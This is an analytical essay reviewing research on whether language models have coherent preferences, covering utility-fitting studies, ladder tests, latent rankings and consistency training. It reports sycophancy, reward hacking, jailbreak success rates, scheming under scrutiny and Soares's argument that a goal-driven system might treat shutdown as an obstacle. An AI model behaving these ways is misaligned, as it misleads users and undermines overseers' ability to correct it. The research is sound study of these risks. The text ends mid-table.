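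It is also unclear what it would mean for a real system to be internally coherent. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically today, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. We understand this comparison because we know what a person inside a car is, but nobody can yet identify the corresponding parts of an AI. Grace's tentative definition of a preference still relies on behaviour, namely a tendency to favour certain outcomes across circumstances.

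One critic likened utility to health points in a video game. Health points may help doctors decide whom to treat first, but they would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver. The analogy seems to fit current language models. Researchers can ask whether a model's choices fit a utility function without knowing whether anything inside the model functions as one, but a prediction that the model will make itself more coherent depends on what is inside.

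### Does general intelligence need a fixed goal?

Some writers think intelligence tends away from the kind of coherence the risk argument needs. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous DragonGod (2023) defines strong coherence as acting, at least approximately, to maximise the expected value of a single, unchanging utility function. No known animal fits this description. Evolution selected mammals only for reproductive success, yet they came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as evidence that optimisation produces values that influence decisions in some contexts and not in others. Training a neural network on one objective might also produce such values.

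nostalgebraist (2022), in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, asks what a fixed goal would even contribute. An AI that plays chess in order to make paperclips wins because of its chess skills. The paperclip goal is a wrapper that decides when to use them. Humans pulled ahead of other apes without a wrapper of this kind, and they often change their goals and welcome the change. nostalgebraist also separates fixed preferences from consistent ones. A person could have perfectly transitive preferences this year and different, equally transitive preferences next year. The risk argument needs both properties, since an agent that is open to changing its goals has less reason to resist correction.

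One argument from commenters was that a superintelligent system would refine its messy, context-dependent values into something like a utility function to get more of what it wants. DragonGod, who would refuse a pill that had this effect, answered that an agent with changeable values needn't want this. A commenter on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* argued that the parts of a mind that cooperate will achieve more than the parts that work against each other, and will gradually bring the others into cooperation. But if different values are active in different situations, they may seldom compete.

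An agent could plausibly stop its values from interfering with each other without merging them into one. Someone who cares about both work and family, for example, might stop promising the same evening to both. This would remove waste but leave both values in place. The pressure Grace describes would favour such a change, but it is hard to see why it would push much further once the waste was gone.

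A more worrying reply is that incoherent agents might build coherent ones. Humans are already trying to build new kinds of AI, and a later AI system could put a capable mind inside a loop that scores every plan against a fixed goal. DragonGod doubts that anyone knows how to design a competent system like this, since only learning has produced capable systems so far. The commenter replied that AI systems might work it out later, even if the result was inefficient and a bad idea. The argument doesn't require the first systems to become coherent, so evidence that today's models are inconsistent does little to answer it.

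### What long tasks demand

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that the pressure towards coherence comes from the work itself. Anyone carrying out a large project meets obstacles that nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would never finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to some target, whatever gets in the way. Soares uses "wanting" to mean this pattern of behaviour. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to talk about its goals.

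Soares thinks the system's target could differ from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans want things like good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system that is good at getting around obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

The argument is convincing about behavior within a task. Models have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote, and a model that spends a day on a software fault does have to keep returning to it. But the model doesn't need a goal after the fault is fixed, and the next user can give it a different one. Long-task coherence therefore doesn't require one goal that persists across tasks. That may not be reassuring, because a model that pursues a goal for a day still has time to do harm. A reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out that a system can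 also care about acting with integrity while it pursues a long-term goal, as people do, and can put integrity first when the two conflict.

### Training models to answer consistently

Developers are already using the second of Grace's routes, for practical reasons that don't depend on a theory of rational choice. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train models to give the same answer in every language. Their example of the problem is a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in English but Sydney in Swahili.

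Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply the idea to safety. (Shah is one of the team.) Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In both cases, extra text changes an answer that should have stayed the same. The first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

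1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a factual question, and record its answer.
2. Wrap the same question in misleading text, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.
3. Train the model to give its original answer to the wrapped prompt.

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. It minimises

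$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{\text{init}}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h_{t,l}$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and "init" marks the model as it was before this training. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. A preliminary test suggested that this could work. When the team copied the clean activations into a small model as it read the wrapped prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

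Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, without making the models worse at ordinary questions. BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two test sets of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT.

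These methods train a model to behave on all prompts as it already does on clean ones. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only examples where the model answered the clean prompt safely, and they warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this danger at the UK AI Security Institute. They deliberately gave 108 models bad habits, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The results depended on the habit:

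| Habit | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) | 63% |
| Relying on spurious patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

In the sycophancy test, a user suggested a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Unlike the models that Irpan and colleagues used, the tested models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so training them to be consistent spread the sycophancy.

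Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle habits and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic models nearly always produced the same mixture of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. But in a control experiment, training models on their own answers, with no consistency step, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. So the consistency step may explain the growth in sycophancy better than the decline in reward hacking. Sycophancy also grew mostly in models without the usual post-training. In one comparison, it rose by 19.8 percentage points in these models and hardly changed in versions trained to follow instructions.

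### Do consistent answers lead to consistent goals?

Consistency training of this kind removes framing sensitivity, which is only one way for preferences to be incoherent. A model could have circular preferences and still answer each question the same way in every language and wording. Training it to repeat its answers would make those circular preferences more stable. Developers would have to compare its answers to different questions to remove them.

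Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general method that could do this. They want developers to score groups of answers together, and one version of their objective is

$$\max_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective, and $\phi$ scores how well the answers $y$ to a group of related prompts $x$ fit together, for example 0 if they do and −1 if they don't. $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective is still needed because without it a model could avoid every contradiction by never saying anything definite. Since $\phi$ can express any relation between answers, a developer could write a $\phi$ that penalises circular preferences, though Pres and colleagues' examples concern problems such as sycophancy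 and factual contradictions.

They would also train models to act consistently with their descriptions of themselves. If a model says it would refuse a request and then complies, training can change either the description or the behaviour. Changing the behaviour combines Grace's first two routes, because the developers run the training but the model's description determines what behaviour they train for.

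Pressure to answer consistently might begin to produce something like consistent goals. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is under strong pressure to be consistent everywhere, representing "who I am" and "what I tend to do" may be more efficient than storing thousands of separate habits. Such a model could more easily recognise when it is being trained or tested, and could plan further ahead. If it had learned to look well behaved under scrutiny, it might also become better at that. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately would be easier to oversee, and might even report an intention to deceive. That depends on the descriptions being honest, and they concede that agreement between a model's behaviour and its explanations doesn't guarantee honesty.

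The evidence so far concerns habits. Sycophancy can spread across contexts without the model planning anything, so its growth under consistency training doesn't show that the model has formed a goal. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. They expect scheming to be a stable failure like sycophancy, in which case consistency training could strengthen it.

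## Do a model's stated preferences fit one utility function?

The best-known measurement of how coherent language models' preferences are comes from Mazeika and colleagues, whose 2025 study covered 23 models. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others concern everyone, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models were shown two states at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to pick the one they would prefer.

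The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The team asked the model about 8,965 of these pairs, 20 times each, reversing the order of the two outcomes in half the questions. Most of the questions compared outcomes that the model seemed to value about equally. After each round, an algorithm estimated how much the model valued each outcome, then looked for outcomes that had similar estimates and few comparisons so far.

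### Turning answers into utilities

A model often gives different answers to the same question, so the team needed a formula that allows for chance. It used one that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. Each outcome has a utility that fluctuates around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. To find how often that is $x$ and not $y$, first divide the difference between their means by their combined spread:

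$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The agent then chooses $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at 0 and about 0.84 at 1. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while a coffee mug has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the means is 1, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1, so $z$ is 1 and the agent chooses the horse about 84% of the time. If the horse's mean were 1.0, the agent would choose it about 69% of the time.

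A computer then adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every outcome until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. Each outcome has only one mean, so the formula cannot reproduce circular preferences and will fit poorly if a model's answers contain many of them.

### How good is the fit?

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs that they had kept out of the fitting. They did the same for a program that answers "A" or "B" at random:

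| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out preferences predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers going to the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The random program scores above 50% in the second row because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Its cycle rate is harder to explain, since fair coin tosses should produce a cycle in only 25% of triples. How the team counted ties may explain the difference.

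These results partly answer Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. The utilities can depend only on the 500 descriptions and must predict choices that weren't used to fit them, a test that random answers fail. But pairs drawn at random include many easy ones, such as a horse against an asteroid impact, which almost any sensible ranking would get right.

The fit's accuracy rose with the models' capability, correlating at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cycles became rarer as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.79 on a logarithmic scale. More capable models also favoured one outcome in a pair more firmly, which the team interprets as their preferences becoming more complete. That interpretation is reasonable for pairs with a clear winner, but pairs that stay near 50% could still be preferential gaps.

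The team also tested gambles, because maximising expected utility takes more than a ranking of outcomes. Models compared options such as a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and the team checked whether each gamble's utility matched the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The mismatch shrank as capability rose (a correlation of −0.87). It also shrank with capability when models had to work out the probabilities themselves (−0.68). For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the weighted average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

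The team also trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. The probe did little better than chance on a model with a billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion it was nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. So large models contain information about how they will rank outcomes. The probe's success doesn't show that a model uses this information when it chooses, or that it would use the same information in a different kind of situation.

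### What averaging over both orders hides

Asking each question in both orders stops a fixed habit of favoring the first or second option from distorting the utilities. But averaging the answers hides how much the order affects them. Suppose one model picks the horse 8 times out of 10 in either order. Another picks it 10 times out of 10 when it comes first and 6 times out of 10 when it comes second. Both choose the horse 80% of the time overall, so they get the same utilities, even though the order affects only the second model's answers.

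Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that models use the order to express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. In doubtful cases, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Across many models, the utilities also predicted held-out choices better when the team treated such cases as ties.

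This is good evidence that order matters mainly when a model has no firm preference, but weaker evidence that the model is indifferent. A model with a preferential gap between the car and any sum from $2,000 to $6,000 would have given the same answers at all three prices.

Averaging over the two orders can't hide much inconsistency in GPT-4o's answers. An outcome that wins 90% of the answers overall must win at least 80% in its less favourable order. GPT-4o's average is 90.3%, so it could be always answering "A" in at most about a fifth of its comparisons.

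Other models have much larger biases. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and estimated the bias separately. Given two equally attractive work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first at odds of about 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would choose the second at odds of about 40 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases on average.

### One question, two exchange rates

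Mazeika and colleagues also varied the framing of their questions in ways other than order. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But none of these versions described what happens to the people in the option that the model turns down.

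That omission matters for the study's most widely discussed result, the rates at which models trade some people's lives against others'. The team asked about saving $N$ people of a group $X$ from terminal illness, for various groups and numbers, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The logarithm means that each doubling of $N$ adds the same amount of utility. If two groups share the same slope $a$, saving $N_X$ people from one is as good as saving $N_Y$ from the other when

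$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

This ratio is called the exchange rate. The team reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A forum commenter reran the experiment with the released code and got an exchange rate of 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life. But the commenter suspected that models were comparing two pieces of news, without assuming that choosing one would prevent the other. GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose $30 over saving a person from terminal illness, and its explanation mentioned the benefits of having $30 but not that the person would die.

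The commenter therefore added the loss to each option, so that the model chose between saving 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died and saving 500 Muslims while 600 Christians died. The exchange rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7.

The order of these groups stayed the same, but the utility difference behind the first rate shrank to about a fifth of its former size (from ln 5.9 ≈ 1.77 to ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34, in units of $a$). GPT-4o would save one atheist over three Christians at a rate of 5.9, but would save the three Christians at 1.4.

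The study's lead author replied that the team had meant the questions to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. Questions that state the losses describe different states, so the utilities needn't match. The published version acknowledges a related limitation, that each model may use its own baseline. If a model's baseline already includes a cure for cancer, the model might assign little value to news of one.

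The commenter answered that, on this reading, the rates don't measure the value of lives. Hearing that an American has recovered from malaria could be bad news, because it might mean malaria is spreading in the United States. The lead author thought this didn't apply to terminal illness, which exists everywhere. But they also accepted that models have no single utility function, and reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason first.

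One utility function can therefore describe GPT-4o's answers to one form of the question very well. Describing its answers to a more explicit version takes a different function, which ranks these groups in the same order but sets different trade-offs between them. For an agent that takes gambles, the trade-offs matter as much as the ranking.

### A harder test

Fitting a utility function to a model's preferences over a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show that the same values extend to new cases. In June 2026, Ajayi and colleagues tested whether they do by making outcomes gradually better or worse and checking whether models' preferences changed accordingly.

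They took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven versions with the original. The versions could differ only in the quality or degree of one property, so a poor generator could become an excellent one but not five generators.

A bad ladder would make a coherent model look incoherent, so the team corrected some by hand and then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check all 146. To pass, a ladder needed GPT-5.5 to prefer the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons and to put the seven shuffled versions in the right order. GPT-5.5 also looked for steps that were ambiguous or changed more than the chosen property. The experiment used the 100 ladders that passed every check.

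The team compared each of the seven versions with 30 fixed statements about other outcomes. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order. The seven versions' win rates against one statement form a curve, and each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve is monotone if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% form a monotone curve. If the fifth rate were 45% instead of 65%, the curve would not be monotone, even though the fifth version would have won only one trial fewer than the fourth.

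On average, 59.5% of the curves were monotone, so the models often failed to favour the better version in a ladder consistently when they compared it with something else. But when they compared versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

For each model, the table gives the share of curves that are monotone and the share that pass the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a statistical test of whether choices follow the order of the ladder. A curve can pass this test despite small dips.

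| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
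| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Reasoning raised the monotone share for five of the six models tested with and without it, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less consistent. The gain was largest for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models. With reasoning, Nano had a higher monotone share than the full GPT-5.4 had without it.

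Model size made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, which are tiny by current standards, scored about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation) and suggest this might make the small models more coherent. Distillation also makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

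The results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average monotone share was 68% for life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Reasoning raised the share for life and species to 89%, but the other two only to 43% and 39%. The team suggests that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are sharper over religion than over saving lives. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so the religion figure could just reflect one awkward set of sentences.

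### What a failed curve means

The monotone share is easy to misread, partly because a flat curve counts as monotone. A program that always answered "A" would choose every version in exactly half its trials, so all of its curves would be monotone. A model can also produce a flat curve for a good reason, such as preferring every version of a small benefit to a terrible disaster. Such a curve is coherent, but it is little evidence of whether the model responds to the improvements.

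This affects the ranking of the models. Ajayi and colleagues observe that Claude Opus 4.6's average win rates stayed notably flat along the ladders. With reasoning on, it had the highest share of monotone curves and the lowest share of curves with a significant trend. Reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all six models tested with and without it, so part of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

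The measure is also harsh on small dips. Suppose two neighbouring versions each have a true win rate of 50%, and all 20 trials for each are independent. The chance that both win the same number of trials is

$$\frac{\binom{40}{20}}{2^{40}} \approx 0.125$$

The better version will do worse than its neighbour in half of the remaining cases, or about 44% of all cases. If all seven versions had a true win rate of 50%, fewer than 1 curve in 100 would be monotone, even though the underlying preferences would contain no reversals.

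The trials were not independent, however, because the team set the temperature to 0. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models choosing between films at this setting gave the same answer to a repeated question 96% to 100% of the time, on average. If the models in the ladder test were equally repetitive, the 20 trials provided little more information than two, one for each order. Most win rates would then be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. Chance variation between repeats would explain few of the dips, and the trend test would make its result look more certain than it is, because it counts each repeat as new evidence.

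Temperature 0 creates a different problem, because the software picks the answer with the higher score, however small the lead. If "A" scores 2.01 and "B" scores 2.00, the model answers "A" every time at temperature 0, but only 50.2% of the time at temperature 1, the setting that Mazeika and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Near a tie, a trivial difference in wording can therefore reverse all ten answers in one order. The resulting dip reflects a real change in the model's answer, but the underlying change in the scores may be tiny.

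GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest share of monotone curves, at 10.1%, although 87.4% of its curves showed a significant trend. The model had only the first stage of training, and the team calculated its preferences from token probabilities instead of counting answers. This may explain the low share, because exact probabilities hardly ever tie, so even a tiny dip makes a curve non-monotone. The other 15 configurations average 62.8%.

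A failed curve doesn't necessarily show circular preferences either. If the win rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model still usually prefers the better version of the outcome to the fixed statement. A fall from 100% to 0% does make the preferences circular, since the model prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the statement, and the statement to the better version. After a fall from 100% to 50%, a trader could exploit the model if the even split means indifference, but not if it means a preferential gap. The monotone share counts all three cases equally as failures.

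### Why both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues counted how many single choices a utility function predicts, whereas Ajayi and colleagues counted how many curves contain no mistake at all. A monotone curve has to survive six steps from one version to the next. If each step had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, the whole curve would pass with a probability of

$$0.92^6 \approx 0.61$$

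This is close to the observed 59.5%, but only by coincidence, because the 92% measures something else and the steps of a curve aren't independent. The calculation still shows how the success rate can be high on single choices but much lower on whole curves.

The ladder data also show the kind of regularity that Mazeika and colleagues found. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial that the ladder's version won and one that it lost, the formula assigned the higher probability to the winning trial 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the team shuffled the positions on the ladder. The models clearly respond to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

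The pairs also differ in how close their outcomes are in value. Most outcomes on the original list are far enough apart that noisy valuations can still rank them. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together by design, so the same noise can put them in the wrong order.

The fitted utilities can contain similar errors about sums of money. The forum commenter noticed that they sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although the models tended to choose correctly when asked about such pairs directly. The lead author replied that the amounts usually came out in the right order once the team compared every pair, so some of these errors come from too few comparisons. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which fits utilities to newer models, therefore checks whether saving more people or animals of the same kind gets a higher utility.

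Despite the remaining errors, the utilities can predict many of a model's stated preferences. But they don't establish that those preferences satisfy the axioms, which allow no exceptions.

### Are newer and more capable models more coherent?

Studies of newer models have also found good fits, though usually with a narrower range of options. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach, comparing all 10,296 possible pairs ten times each. A single utility function reproduced 92.79% of the preferences, and 99.78% of the sampled triples contained no cycle.

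This consistency is impressive, but the scenarios made it easier to achieve. They were written in sets of three: one followed an educational principle, one was neutral and one violated the principle. Many pairs therefore compared good teaching with bad, and a model could answer them consistently if it knew what educators approve of.

The models were less consistent about films, which are closer to a matter of taste. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples were cycles, depending on the model. This is still well below the 25% that random choices would produce.

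Wang and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence on capability, with 20 models from ten companies. The models chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it, so these are revealed preferences. More capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with a general index of capability). The correlation was −0.60 without the models most biased towards one position.

The trend was less robust when the models chose between work assignments and started on the one they picked. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation was only −0.25, and with 13 models left, chance could easily explain it. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever causes it. That is a fair point about coherence, but the filtered results suggest that much of the improvement on these tasks comes from weak models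 losing their position bias, and less of it from models developing more orderly values.

Models show a similar contrast in decisions about time. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), models had to choose between a short-term and a long-term option for a given time horizon. With horizons of one to five years, where the short-term option was the rational choice, the large commercial models were 95% to 100% coherent. Most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%. But Anthropic's Claude models got their perfect scores by always choosing the short-term option for horizons under ten years. At longer horizons, two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose based on the order of the options.

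Together, these studies support a trend toward more coherent preferences from very weak models to competent ones. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, some of which could barely do the task, so a strong correlation across their range is unsurprising. Among the models that companies now offer for serious work, the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in stronger models when they chose questions, while the ladder test showed no benefit from size within the GPT-5.4 family. The tests also measure different things, since a model can avoid cycles among a fixed set of questions and still respond unevenly when one outcome gets slightly better.

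Even a utility function that fits a model's preferences very well describes the model only in the role it was playing at the time. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares separate utility functions for six personas and the default assistant over 6,000 tasks. No correlation between any two was stronger than 0.51, positive or negative, and an evil persona's utilities were negatively correlated with those of several others. A developer who gives a model a new persona may therefore also change its utility function.

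## Is the inconsistency noise, missing preference, or several preferences?

A model that contradicts itself may have one stable ranking of the options and make random errors when it answers. Mazeika and colleagues assumed this when they fitted their utilities. Or the model may have no preference, so that its answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. It may also have several rankings, each consistent, and answer from different ones on different occasions. We can't distinguish these possibilities from a single forced choice. *Mind the Gap* notes that such a choice merges strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into one letter.

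The three explanations do make different predictions:

- **Random error.** The model should mostly contradict itself about options that it values almost equally, and cycles should disappear if researchers ask each question often enough.
- **No preference.** The answer should follow the irrelevant cue and change when researchers change the cue. Slightly improving one option should make no difference.
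- **Several rankings.** Cycles can survive any amount of repetition, even though none of the rankings contains one.

### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

Suppose a model has three rankings of A, B and C, and each is active a third of the time:

| Active ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
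| Majority | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

A researcher who asked each question many times would conclude that the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Voting can produce the same kind of cycle, as it did for Bales's company boards. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that this also happens inside language models. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many people who may judge the same comparison differently.

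Several rankings can't produce just any pattern, though. Write $P_{AB}$ for the probability that the model picks A over B. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So A must beat C at least as often as the first two hold together, which is at least $P_{AB} + P_{BC} - 1$ of the time. Therefore

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \leq 1$$

In the example above, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit. If a model picked A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, the left side would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain those choices.

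Psychologists use the same inequality on people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Their choices varied from one occasion to the next, but a ranking that changed between occasions and was consistent on each one could explain the variation.

### Can random error around one ranking explain the answers?

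If the inconsistency is random error, each option has a fixed score. The model in effect adds some error to both scores and picks the option that comes out higher. Suppose A scores above B and B above C. The gap between A and C is then at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. This requirement is strong stochastic transitivity:

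$$\text{if } P_{AB} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } P_{BC} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ then } P_{AC} \geq \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$$

A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it picks A over C only 65% of the time, it falls 15 percentage points short, even though its preferences contain no cycle. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) expresses the same idea as a rule that if A ranks above B, A should beat any third option at least as often as B does.

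The reasoning works for errors of any shape, provided they are independent and have the same distribution for every option. It can fail if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean scores of 1, 0 and −1, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. By Thurstone's formula, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. These rates violate the requirement even though they come from a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation, so a violation doesn't by itself refute their model. A majority cycle would refute it, because in their model the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

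Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They also answered dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project that asked the public whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. Each task had 50 items. The team asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

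Some violations will occur by chance in any limited set of answers. To estimate how many, the team used each item's average win rate as a stand-in for its score. They fitted a curve that turned the difference between two win rates into a probability of winning. The curve could take any shape that never fell. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones.

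Mixing several wordings and orders could itself create violations, so the team repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess violations remained in all eight, but their size varied enormously. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the average shortfall was about 9 percentage points larger than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points larger, which is statistically detectable but hardly matters.

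In one example, GPT-OSS 20B's preferences form a full cycle. The model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal noise can't produce a majority cycle. Several rankings can, but only if the other two preferences are weak. If the model sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete 90% of the time, the other two percentages could total at most 110%, for example 55% each.

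### How many rankings does a model seem to have?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. To produce an answer, it first draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it ignores the ranking and tosses a fair coin, because language models often decline to choose in hard moral cases or state that they are picking at random. Otherwise it compares the two items' scores in that ranking, with some noise. The probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

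$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$.

The team summarised the result as an effective number of rankings:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

Three equally weighted rankings give 3, and unequal weights give less. The human answers to the Moral Machine split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives about 2.6.

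| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
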